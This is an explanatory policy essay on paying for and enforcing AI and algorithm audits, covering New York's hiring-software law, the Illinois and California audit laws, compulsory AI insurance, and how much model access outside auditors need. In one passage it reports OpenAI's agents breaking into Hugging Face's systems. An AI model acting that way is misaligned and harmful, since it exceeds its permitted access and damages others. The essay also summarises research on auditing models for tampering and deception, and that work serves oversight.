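Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some didn't use such software and others could decide that the law didn't cover them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other evidence.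 An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that recruiters give interviews equal weight, and outsiders can't check whether that's true.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the software is fair, but employers with worse results may have kept them private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a published audit that reveals discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

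The city also enforced the law badly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by New York State's comptroller, who checks how public bodies use their money and powers. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in 32 companies' published audits, where city officials had found only one. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department.

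The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. The department has also created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with a starting budget of $4 million. They will work on many consumer and labor issues besides hiring software. An audit law makes companies pay for audits, but the government still has to pay staff who can judge their quality.

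Illinois avoided some of New York's mistakes in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls it the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers, and reports that OpenAI endorsed it. From 2028 it will apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. These thresholds make it hard for a company to argue that the law doesn't cover it. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must be independent and have expertise in frontier safety, and that companies must send a redacted report to the state and publish it.

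The law still has weaknesses. Auditors will check whether a company follows the law and its own safety plan, which is easier than establishing that a model is safe. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company covered.

Two California laws from September 2026 will require AI auditors to register and avoid conflicts of interest. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws don't require any AI company to get an audit, despite the misleading headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But an audit may reduce a company's legal liability, which gives some companies a reason to buy one.

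Congress could replace parts of these laws. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill that would require registered outside evaluators to regularly review the largest developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would also override some state rules on outside evaluation.

### Making companies buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would make labs pay for risk before an accident happens. Suppose an insurer thinks a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The insurer would charge at least $100 million a year for full cover. A safety method that halved the chance could reduce the annual premium by $50 million, so the lab would have reason to pay $10 million for the method. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) describes a similar argument from the trade group techUK, which expects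 safer systems to get lower premiums.

Nobody sells cover on that scale. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a $50 million policy for AI errors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and the head of a specialist AI insurer says that policies worth billions don't exist. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of the loss in the example, so the insurer would have little reason to worry about the rest. Small policies may still help, because insurers often test the AI for errors before selling one.

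Many ordinary insurers are trying to avoid AI altogether. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, new standard forms let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One executive thought insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company. Insurers are more afraid that a fault in one popular model could lead thousands of its users to make claims at once.

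Insurers have a mixed record on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that they have paid for safety research and enforced safety codes in some industries. In others, they have underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. The article proposes that the government require a few major AI developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. Since the labs would share one another's losses, they would have a reason to share the cost of a safety method that helped them all. A lab couldn't use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then be checking its own work.

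Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for an AI insurance company, though the company didn't fund the research. The proposal looks most useful for disasters that are large but survivable. Even a mutual insurer owned by the richest labs couldn't pay for the worst disasters, and insurance can't compensate anyone after human extinction. It would also do little for people kept in jail by a faulty risk score, because few of them sue and the expected claims would be small.

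### When money can replace access

Many outside researchers need a company's cooperation as well as money. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from their report, and a larger grant wouldn't have changed any of these terms.

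Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor can make up for limited access to a model with more data and computing. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's access, number of queries and size. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive for catching a developer who secretly swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. To detect lies by language models, auditors needed some access to the inner layers, but more access didn't always help.

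The fairness test used 1,650 artificial models with only five inputs each, so real court software could be harder to audit. The test still suggests that money and public records may be enough for many fairness audits. Its auditors were very small, with at most 200,000 adjustable parameters, so an auditor of court software probably needs a statistician and good records much more than a supercomputer. Tests for deception or tampering, however, will usually need a law or a contract that gives outsiders access.

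| Area | Why private money is missing | Who could pay | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of criminal-justice algorithms | Sellers may lose customers, agencies would rather wait for someone else to pay, and the people harmed can't afford it | Foundations, for audits that agencies don't want; national governments, for routine tests | Grants, advance purchase commitments, and audit laws with a public register and paid inspectors |
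| Privacy methods for small public datasets | Hospitals and local governments have small budgets, and big technology companies don't have the problem | Research agencies and foundations | Prizes for methods, and a focused research organization to maintain the software |
| Private testing of companies' models by outsiders | Companies gain little from helping outsiders look for faults | Governments, with the cost of tests falling on the companies | Grants for trial audits, then laws that require access |
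| Long-term interpretability | A complete explanation would be hard to sell and might never arrive | Research agencies and patient foundations | Long grants to several competing teams, and shared computing |
| Independent tests of interpretability tools | Labs prefer to judge their own monitors | Governments, or labs through a levy | Grants, public rankings and required access |

Audit laws and research grants work best together, because a law can create demand for auditors faster than universities can train them. Illinois's audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, less than 13 months from now. A foundation or agency that wants those audits to use good tests would need to start funding them almost immediately.
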